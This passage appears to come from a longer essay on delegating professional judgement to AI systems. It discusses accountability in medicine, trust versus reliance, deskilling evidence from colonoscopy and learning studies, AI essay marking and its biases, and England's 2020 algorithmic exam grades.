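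A doctor who must approve a hundred of an AI system's prescriptions an hour takes the blame for decisions they don't control. The patient can sue the doctor, but the doctor can't explain the decision because they never considered it. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks", and argue that they result from how people design organisations, not from AI as such. They recommend that public bodies keep clear and just lines of human accountability, and that staff who work with a system be able to check that it is working correctly. For accountability to be just, an overseer should answer only for what they had the time, information and authority to change, and the managers who set the pace should answer for the rest.

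### A doctor who owns the risk

In an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, quoted at length by UVA Research News, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that the doctor should have real control. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but say that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer. Good doctors often depart from the guidelines because a patient differs from the people in the trials, "and someone must answer for that deviation". They conclude that the doctor's lasting role is to own the risk of acting under uncertainty. This ownership is real only if the doctor "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome", so merely signing an AI system's decision would not be enough.

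They also think that having a stake improves the decision. A doctor who will have to answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) offers some support for this. Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid.

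Having something at stake can change how people weigh their options without improving their judgement. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, compared American service members treated in military hospitals, who could not sue for malpractice at the time, with patients who could. Doctors gave the service members about 5 per cent less intensive hospital care, with no measurable harm to their health. The threat of a lawsuit had apparently led doctors to provide more care without benefiting patients. The military doctors still had to face their patients and superiors, so this is evidence only about legal liability. The effect of accountability in work with AI is largely unknown. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

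Taking responsibility for the risk may also be valuable in itself. If so, we have to decide how many extra injuries it is worth. Suppose a health service writes 100,000 prescriptions a year for new infections. If the AI system decided alone, there would be 20 serious injuries. If a doctor reasoned about every case and had the last word, there would be 30, because doctors would sometimes overrule the system when it was right. Each patient would then face an extra risk of one in 10,000. Some people would accept that risk to have a doctor take on their case, and it would not be irrational to do so.

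Having a doctor own the decision looks less attractive to the ten extra people who are injured. They would have a doctor to answer for their injury, but they could have avoided the injury by doing without the doctor. Since most patients never need anyone to answer for a harm, the main benefit of ownership would have to be what the other 99,970 get from it, such as knowing that somebody has thought about their case. Few would think that benefit justified the extra risk if it were one in 100.

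The harm from letting doctors own decisions depends on the kind of decision, though, and Parsons and Rodman's argument is most persuasive where that harm is smallest. A doctor who overrides the system to suit the patient's priorities has not added an error. But whether two drugs interact dangerously has a correct answer, and letting the doctor own that judgement could lead to deaths. The system could block such combinations while the doctor still owned the rest of the decision.

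### What an institution can supply

An injured patient can have someone to turn to even when no doctor takes personal responsibility. In 1994 Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips published a survey of 227 patients and relatives who were suing over medical injuries. The respondents wanted money, but also an explanation, a sign that staff understood what they had suffered, and assurance that the same thing would not happen to others. Different organisations can supply each of these.

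Compensation is the easiest form of accountability to arrange, though civil law may not provide it by default. To win a negligence claim, a patient must usually show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the injury. English courts have traditionally asked whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the doctor did. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence, but an AI system is not an employee and cannot be negligent. The patient would therefore have to show that the clinic was careless in choosing, installing or monitoring it.

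The patient could instead claim against the manufacturer. Under the product liability rules of many countries, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took care. But the patient still has to prove a defect, which is hard when the product makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. Countries also differ on whether software counts as a product.

Legislators can close this gap without deciding who is to blame. Since 1974 New Zealand has had a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries, including many injuries from medical treatment, without requiring them to prove fault. A levy on clinics and manufacturers could finance a similar fund for AI. If each paid according to the harm its systems caused, rather than a flat rate, they would also have a reason to be more careful. Private insurers can create the same incentive by charging higher premiums for systems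 with a bad record.

The clinic can explain, at least in part, why the system prescribed the drug. It can say what it knew about the system's errors, why it judged them acceptable and what it has changed since. An insurer or a fund cannot give this explanation, because it had no part in the decision. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began to disclose mistakes openly, apologise and offer compensation where they had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not account for the whole drop. But it shows that an institution can offer the explanation and apology that people often want from a doctor.

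Institutions are also better placed than doctors to prevent the next injury. A doctor who learns from a mistake treats later patients more carefully, but a company that finds the cause of a missed interaction can correct it for every clinic. Große (2026) makes a related point in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, writing as a medical student whose supervisor expected AI to take over listening to hearts with a stethoscope. Große thinks that a doctor should have to justify relying on such a tool, but that medical schools are accountable for the risks if they stop teaching the skill, a decision no individual doctor makes.

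An institution is a poorer substitute for an answerable person when the decision was a choice between values. If an AI system chose comfort care for an unconscious woman, her son may accept that it predicts patients' wishes well on average and still ask why it was right to let his mother die. The hospital can explain its policy, but nobody there reached a judgement about her, so any reasons they gave for one would be made up afterwards. The lack of a human judgement may also be a wrong in itself, whether or not the choice was correct.

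### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

Patients often want someone they can trust before a decision is made, as well as someone to answer for it afterwards. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. Hatherley imagines a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner leaves every Monday at nine. The burglar relies on her to go out, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. A man in chronic pain who sees his doctor of 15 years does trust that doctor. On some philosophical accounts, the difference is that he expects the doctor to act out of goodwill or concern for his interests. On others, he thinks that the doctor *ought* to help him, and would be at fault for not trying.

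Hatherley argues that an AI system can't be trusted, because it has no motives and cannot bear obligations. We may be certain that the sun will rise, but we don't trust it to. Once a system is more accurate than doctors, they will have to defer to it, and patients will depend on something they can't trust. Hatherley fears that relationships in medicine will become shallower as a result.

The distinction between trust and reliance is sound, but how much is lost without trust depends on what trust is good for. Hatherley cites evidence that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and follow advice. People might do some of this with a machine they merely rely on, and some may find it easier to tell an embarrassing truth to something that can't be embarrassed for them. Trust also makes betrayal possible. A patient might reasonably prefer a skilful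 surgeon who doesn't care about them to a devoted but less skilful one.

Depending on a machine need not replace trust in a person. The man in pain may trust his doctor partly because he believes she would not use a bad system on him. His trust would be misplaced only if she knew nothing about the system, or if the clinic gave her no choice. With an autonomous system there may be no such doctor, but he can still trust the clinic. Hatherley's argument deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, which matters most in that case. If the clinic promised its patients that it would test the system every month and then stopped to save money, it would have betrayed them, even if the system never made a mistake.

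## What delegation does to skill and character

Delegating judgement to an AI system can change a clinic's doctors, even if the clinic tests the system every month, explains its mistakes and compensates the people it injures. Doctors who no longer make a judgement themselves may become worse at making it. Virtue ethicists are concerned about character as well as skill, because they think judging well is partly a matter of character, which needs exercise.

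### How practical wisdom grows

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be brilliant at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom. Geometry consists of general truths, while practical wisdom also requires a grasp of particular situations, which people gain only through long experience. Every medical student knows that doctors should be honest, but it takes experience to notice that a man who keeps asking about the anaesthetic really wants to know whether he will die, and to judge how much to tell him the night before his operation.

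Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues the way they acquire crafts. They become builders by building, and they become just by acting justly. He added that people also become bad builders by building, which is why learners need teachers. Tsai and Ku, two philosophers who have written about AI and practical wisdom, also require that wise people know why they act well. Someone who copied correct answers from an AI system would not meet this requirement.

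In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe practical wisdom as uncodifiable, meaning that nobody can write down rules that give the right answer in every situation. They infer that AI systems cannot have it, since engineers would probably have programmed it into them if they could. This inference is weak, because AI systems have learned to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can write down adequate rules for that either. Uncodifiability still matters for how people learn, though, because if no manual can teach practical wisdom, doctors have to learn it from cases.

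The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino put practical wisdom at the centre of medicine. He held that a doctor must work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) apply his account to AI. They think that AI can help to establish what is wrong and what can be done, but that deciding what should be done requires practical wisdom. Suppose tests show that an old man has a narrowed heart valve, and he could have open-heart surgery, a less invasive procedure or drugs. He looks after a wife with dementia and cannot leave her for weeks, which may determine the right choice. A language model could well ask about his wife, so practical wisdom may not be beyond AI, but it is the ability that doctors have most reason to keep.

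### The argument from lost practice

The virtue-based objection to delegation runs as follows:

1. Good professional judgement is partly a virtue, because it requires practical wisdom.
2. People acquire and keep practical wisdom only by making judgements.
3. Delegating judgements to an AI system removes occasions for making them.
4. So professionals who delegate gradually lose practical wisdom, or never acquire it.
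5. Professionals who lack practical wisdom serve people worse in the decisions they still make.
6. So delegation harms the professional and, through the professional, the people they serve.

The best-known source of this argument is Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014). Moral deskilling is the loss of the ability to make moral decisions through lack of practice. Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. She presented deskilling as a danger rather than a certainty, since technology could also improve people's moral skills. But she thought market and cultural forces were not pushing technology in that direction.

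Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extend the worry to everyday decisions such as hiring and lending. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026) sets out their reasoning. Aristotle held that human beings live well by using reason well, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of that. People who stop making practical judgements therefore lose part of a good life, even if the machine's decisions are fairer than theirs. On this view, delegation can harm the professional even if no client is worse off.

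The third premise is the most doubtful. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from technical skill, and reading routine scans mostly exercises technical skill. A radiologist who delegated the scans and spent the time talking to patients might get more practice at moral judgement. But the two kinds of practice are hard to separate in professions where people learn judgement from routine work. A young lawyer who reads hundreds of contracts sees what clients fear and where agreements tend to break down. That experience may later help the lawyer advise a client with a strong case not to sue their own brother.

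Webb (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice*, fears that heavy use of AI will reduce this kind of wisdom among lawyers. Webb points out that the tasks AI does best make up a fairly small share of legal work, but a disproportionate share of junior lawyers' work. Webb also argues that AI tools are unreliable, citing error rates of 17 to 34 per cent that researchers measured in 2024. Those figures are now out of date, but the worry about juniors does not depend on them and becomes more pressing as the tools improve.

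Yang objects to the third premise on different grounds, arguing that people still have a reason to think because they cannot hand their responsibility to an AI system, which cannot bear it. But people can have a reason to think and still not do it. The doctors at Cigna were responsible for every insurance claim they refused, yet they spent 1.2 seconds on each. Yang's conclusion holds at most where an organisation gives people time to deliberate and checks that they have done so.

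Professionals who delegate judgement could lose technical skill, moral perception, and the sense that their decisions are their own. A cardiologist might forget how to read an electrocardiogram. A doctor might stop noticing that a patient's daughter answers every question for her father. Or a doctor might tell a family that "the system recommended comfort care", as if someone else had made the choice.

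George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who ran across his line of fire, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, because the man was so visibly "a fellow creature". Wood and Rebera have this kind of moral perception in mind when they say that a targeting system could correctly identify someone as a lawful target and still miss what counts against attacking him. The argument from lost practice is mainly about moral perception and ownership, but nearly all the evidence is about technical skill.

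### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors carried out without it in the three months afterwards. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

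These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they were using such a system. If that is right, the doctors became less attentive but kept their knowledge, and their attention might recover quickly.

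The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed, but nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting each bowel. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, however. The rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as one would expect if those clinics had been lucky in the first period. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

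*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in Norway that found no deskilling. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the results of both studies, but the Polish and Norwegian rows are not comparable because the Norwegian doctors counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas.

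| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points, close to the Polish estimate. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from AI and seemed to keep their skills afterwards. But they were gaining experience throughout the study, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

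Pedersen and colleagues offer a further explanation, which is that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. This would reassure a hospital that tries AI and abandons it, but not one that keeps the system and occasionally has to do without it.

Other studies of colonoscopy suggest that doctors learn from working with AI. In a three-year study by Okumura and others, described by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes this as reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained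 without it, but they compared only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians and found only the Polish study.

All these doctors still carried out the examination themselves while the AI pointed things out, so the studies tested decision support rather than delegation. Delegation would leave a doctor with much less practice. The nearest example is a group of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

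### Learning with the answers at hand

Researchers have found clearer harm among people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), later published in *PNAS*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on nearly a thousand students. PsyPost reports that the experiment took up four 90-minute sessions at a large high school in Turkey. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI.

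During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor got grades 127 per cent higher. When all the students then took a test without help, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm, but their lead from practice also disappeared. Performance with an AI system is therefore a poor guide to what someone has learned from it.

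Professionals can have the same problem. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked 52 software engineers to complete a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Scientific American. The engineers who used AI did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI system's work.

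A short period of help can also affect how hard people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults fraction problems to solve. Some could use a chatbot that already had the answers, but it was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers.

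The second experiment removed this flaw by testing everyone's ability beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent and the group without AI 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more diligent to begin with. Participants were also paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, so they had far less reason to persist than a doctor whose system has failed during an operation.

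Researchers have hardly measured moral perception. To test whether delegation erodes it, they could ask doctors to watch recorded consultations and say what mattered in them, both before and after a year of delegating decisions to AI. None of the experiments on colonoscopy, mathematics or coding resembles this test. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people behaved less honestly while a machine acted for them, but nobody tested whether they were still less honest a week later.

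There is a little more evidence about ownership. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays using a language model, a search engine or neither. Those who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays. But writing a student essay is very different from deciding someone's treatment, and people who feel less ownership of a text they did not fully write may simply be right.

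### Why the skill might matter if the AI is better

Few people regret losing the ability to calculate square roots by hand. If an AI system is reliably better than professionals at a judgement, its defenders can ask why professionals should keep the ability to make it.

One answer is that systems sometimes fail. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection of adenomas by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose this gain is real, and dependence on the AI lowers detection by 6 points whenever the AI is off. Patients would still be better off overall as long as the system worked more than about 43 per cent of the time (6 ÷ 14.1). Hospital systems are far more dependable than that. The need for a backup is therefore a reason to keep some doctors practised at working without the AI, but a poor reason not to use it.

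The Polish results also raise doubts about whether AI improved detection. The clinics' detection rate was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it in the same months, but it had been 28.4 per cent before AI arrived. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the results to indicate that AI still finds more cancers overall, and asked whether the lost skill then matters, but the earlier rate casts doubt on that reading. A trial in those clinics could have found a three-point improvement from AI while patients were doing no better than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that deskilling has made AI look more useful than it is in some published trials.

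Skill may also matter for oversight. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then expect the same people, now with less practice, to supervise the machine and take over when something difficult happens. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Steve Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots had kept their handling skills fairly well, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without the computer. If other professions are similar, supervisors may lose the mental skills a task requires before the routine physical ones. Overriding an AI system helps only when people can recognise its mistakes, so a supervisor who has lost that ability does little more than approve its output.

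But people can check a system without being able to do its work. A health service can count the cancers that appear after a clear mammogram, or compare two systems' answers, and neither requires anyone who can read mammograms as well as the AI. These checks work when the right answer eventually becomes known. When a system chooses between aggressive treatment and comfort care, nobody can count its mistakes this way, and somebody has to be able to weigh the considerations themselves to tell whether it is choosing well. The argument from oversight is therefore a better reason to preserve practical wisdom than technical skill.

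Delegation may also leave a profession with fewer experts in the future. An experienced lawyer who delegates the reading of contracts still remembers what to look for, but a trainee who never reads them doesn't learn it. A firm that keeps giving this work to trainees pays for their training, while rival firms can hire them once they are good. So each firm has a reason to delegate, even if all of them want experienced lawyers in twenty years.

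In medicine, training can mean worse care for some patients. Inexperienced doctors in Norway found considerably more polyps with AI, so trainees made to work without it could miss growths that the AI would have caught. People have long accepted a similar risk, since every surgeon once performed a first operation. That seems fair because today's patients benefit from surgeons who learned on earlier patients, but it would no longer seem fair if future patients were not going to need the skill being taught.

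Finally, the ability may be valuable in itself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, accept that people who rely on satellite navigation lose little that matters, because map reading is useful only for getting somewhere. They think moral skill is different because it is part of being human, and they quote Vallor's remark that people would be "diminished as creatures" if they could not act justly and compassionately without machines.

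This is the only one of the four answers that would still hold if AI were perfect, so it is the only objection in principle. It is stronger against a whole society that delegates almost everything than against one hospital that delegates one kind of decision. Doctors who let an AI system choose antibiotics still use their moral skill when they deal fairly with colleagues, raise children and comfort frightened patients. David Enoch's charge of self-indulgence applies here too if keeping up the doctor's moral skill puts at greater risk a patient who came to be treated.

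### When refusing to delegate is the vice

Virtue ethics can also support delegation. Pellegrino holds that doctors publicly commit to using their knowledge for the good of the sick. A doctor who takes that commitment seriously cares much more about the patient's recovery than about who gets the credit, and so will want to use an AI system that is clearly better at detecting cancer. Omeljančiuk and colleagues insist on the primacy of clinical judgement, but they agree that refusing without justification to use a tool that reduces error would be a professional failure.

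Professionals can mistake vanity for conscience. In *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), the surgeon Atul Gawande describes asking surgical staff about a safety checklist they had tried. About a fifth had doubts, but 93 per cent would want it used if they were the patient. Doctors can likewise ask themselves whether they would want an AI system used in their own care. A radiologist who would want the system to read their own scan, but insists on reading other people's scans personally, is probably not doing so for the patients' sake.

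Aristotle thought that most virtues lie between two vices. In delegation, one vice is clinging to one's own judgement, and the other is giving it up too easily, from laziness or fear of blame. A doctor who sends scans to an AI system only in order to leave early has the second vice. But the patient gets the same diagnosis that a conscientious doctor using the system would have given, and has no obvious complaint. The doctor's motive is more likely to matter when the system gives an odd result and someone has to stay late to find out why.

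An employer's motives matter as well. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished the goods internal to a practice, which people can gain only by taking part in it, from external goods such as money and prestige. *Virtuous Organizations in the Age of AI* (Giarmoleo, Pablo and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to nursing, whose internal goods include the relationship with the patient and the wisdom and skill that caring requires. A hospital needs money to keep nursing going, but pursuing money can also damage nursing. A robot that lifts patients could spare nurses' backs and leave them more time to talk, or it could turn them into machine operators with twice as many patients each.

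MacIntyre's account allows practices to change, since he defined them partly by the way they extend people's abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. Cardiologists today are less skilled than their predecessors at listening to hearts, but they have learned to interpret ultrasound images. Delegation might similarly lead doctors to develop new skills. Vallor doubts that this will happen by itself. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she warns that current technical, political and economic conditions may break the historical pattern in which automation eventually opened new fields for human expertise.

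Wood and Rebera think that one such field already exists, because using an opaque system well takes practical judgement. They write mainly about soldiers but say the argument also applies to medicine. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which such a system will fail, but they conclude that people can still use it responsibly if they have good judgement and character and know at least roughly what it can do. A doctor who stops to ask whether a patient resembles the people the system was tested on is exercising judgement, even if the system then makes the diagnosis. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource, so if they are right, doctors who delegate routine decisions may have more left for the hard ones.

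This reply weakens the third premise, because it shows that deciding to delegate a judgement can itself require judgement. How much it weakens the premise depends on who decides and how often. If a hospital's managers give a system a single approval covering every case, a few people have exercised judgement once. Doctors who choose case by case exercise it daily, but they must know enough about the underlying task to sense when a case is unusual, and people who have never performed the task may not know enough.

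### Practising with an AI system

Professionals could try to keep a skill by occasionally working without AI. The Polish study suggests that this may not be enough, because its doctors regularly had days without AI, and their detection rate was lower on those days. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Having doctors judge cases before they see the AI's answer can help to expose shared faults. It might also preserve their skill, because each case would give them practice and a correction.

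For moral skill, Landes and colleagues propose a different kind of adviser, a "Socratic" one that teaches through questions. They distinguish learning from an authority from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. An AI system that gives only the verdict that comfort care is right acts as an authority, and leaves the doctor without the moral understanding that Alison Hills describes. A Socratic adviser would instead prompt the doctor to consider what the patient feared most, or whether they would say the same if the patient were younger. Even a system with no understanding of its own could help in this way, because the doctor would reach the conclusion through their own reasoning.

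Landes and colleagues argue that machines can give people new ways of thinking, citing research showing that professional players of the board game Go improved after AI programs revealed new strategies. But Go players learn whether a new idea works by winning or losing, and a doctor who reasons differently about a dying patient gets no such result. A skilful questioner could also lead people to a bad conclusion that they then regard as their own. The proposal is promising for medical schools, where a student can discuss an old case for an hour. It is less useful to a hospital that delegates to save time, because the doctor has to answer the adviser's questions and still make the decision.

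## Grading and teaching

Teachers often hope their judgements will change the student, whereas doctors hope theirs will change a patient's treatment. This matters more for some teaching tasks than others. A final exam score certifies what a student can do once the teaching is over, but comments on a draft are part of the teaching and are useful only if the student writes differently afterwards. Deciding that a student has cheated is an accusation, and deciding what a student should study next affects what they will ever learn to do. In 2024 about a third of teachers used AI in their work, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

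### How closely AI marks match human ones

Essays have no answer key, so researchers compare an AI system's marks with human ones and use the agreement between two human markers as the yardstick. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

*Kappa = 1 − (squared differences between two sets of marks ÷ squared differences expected by chance)*

Quadratic weighted kappa equals 1 if two markers always give the same mark, and 0 if they agree no better than chance. It squares the size of each disagreement, so one disagreement of four marks counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one mark.

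*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested language models on 32,534 answers that students had given in mock GCSEs, practice for the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities.

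| Students' work | Kappa between two human markers | Kappa between the best AI and human markers |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GCSE maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GCSE sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Psychology, Cambridge | Not measured | 0.62 |
| Psychology, Nottingham | Not measured | 0.42 |
| Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | Not measured | 0.35 |

In the GCSE study, the best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. This does not prove that the models marked better. Suppose an essay deserves 20 marks and two examiners give it 17 and 23. A model that gives it 20 is three marks from each of them, while they are six marks apart. In this case the model's mark is correct, but if both examiners overrated conventional stories, a model that also overrated them would do just as well on this measure. The English result also rests on only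 eight questions, and Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams they used.

Each university assignment had only one human mark, so Corsi and colleagues judged the models against older research, in which correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's rank correlation was within that range at Cambridge, but near or below the bottom of it at the other two universities. No model was best at all three. All three models marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low, so averaging their marks did not help. A student whose work deserves a first-class mark could lose it, and a struggling student might not find out how much help they need. Human markers make large mistakes too, but their mistakes are less likely to shift every excellent student's mark in the same direction.

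The GCSE models had detailed mark schemes, which probably explains part of the difference. The psychology models used prompts that the researchers had selected for overall performance, but had no marked examples. An exam board could provide those and might get better results.

The evidence on AI essay grading is mixed. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that language models often matched the level of agreement between human raters on Estonia's national school-leaving essays. But Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which AI tools were too generous on average and did not reliably reproduce human judgement.

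Human marks are sometimes too inconsistent to be a good standard for judging an AI grader. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five experts marked the same physics essays, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.054, close to zero. An AI system could appear to agree with their average simply by giving marks with a similar spread. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) notes that a system more accurate than the human raters would agree with them less. The acne pilot's target of agreement with physicians has the same problem.

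### Bias and checking

Corsi and colleagues found that the models rewarded features of language, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, more than the human markers did. This could disadvantage students who understand the psychology but are writing in a second language, though the study did not compare such students with others. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Williamson describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than at predicting the essay's score. The gap between its marks and human ones also differed between ethnic groups, and the researchers could not tell which features of the essays were responsible. Removing students' names is therefore not enough to make AI marking anonymous, because a model can infer a good deal about writers from their essays.

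Human markers have biases that a machine can avoid. Helen Wang, Jiaxin Pei and Jun Li analysed more than 30 million marks from an online learning platform that presents work in alphabetical order by default. Students whose surnames came late in the alphabet got slightly lower marks, apparently because markers become harsher as they go on. A system that marks each essay separately can't become harsher through fatigue, and exam boards can test it on thousands of essays before they use it.

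Asking teachers to check the AI's marks may not protect students. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were correct. For some teachers the right mark was 8, and for the rest it was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI were further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague, by an estimated 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When it was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The experiment therefore found greater deference to the AI only where it hurt the student. But teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.4 points off on average, although they could practically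 read the right mark off the list.

A teacher who marks the work before seeing the AI's mark is not influenced by it, but saves no time. Marking 1,000 GCSE papers by AI costs between $1 and $120, according to Fox and colleagues, but most of the saving over human marking disappears if a person also reads every paper properly. An exam board could instead have people mark a random sample, along with any paper on which two AI systems disagree. If both systems make the same error, this would catch it only in the random sample.

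For a consequentialist, scoring final exams is a good task to delegate wherever tests on similar students' work show that the AI marks at least as well as the available examiners. Most deontologists can agree, because candidates have a claim to be marked on their own work and by the same standard as everyone else, and an accurate system can satisfy that claim. Few candidates write exam answers in order to communicate with the examiner. Williamson notes that students currently have a legitimate expectation that an expert will mark their exams, but an exam board can change that expectation by announcing a new arrangement before the course begins. Virtue ethicists have more reason to hesitate, because many examiners are also teachers. Marking helps them learn what good work looks like, and they use that knowledge in their classrooms.

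### England's 2020 exam grades

The best-known dispute over automated grading concerns a system that did not read any student's work. In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which largely determine university places. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how it produced grades without them:

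1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject.
2. They also ranked the students, from the strongest to the weakest.
3. A statistical model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. It used the school's results in previous years, adjusted for any difference in how well this year's students had done in earlier exams.
4. Exam boards gave out the predicted grades in order of rank.

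In a large class, the teacher's estimate from the first step therefore had no effect on the final grade. Suppose the model predicted only one A and four Bs for a large chemistry class. The student ranked second would get a B, even if the teacher had seen a year of outstanding work from both of the top two. If the model predicted a fail, the student ranked last would fail. The main exception was for small groups, where teachers' estimates counted for more because the model's predictions were unreliable.

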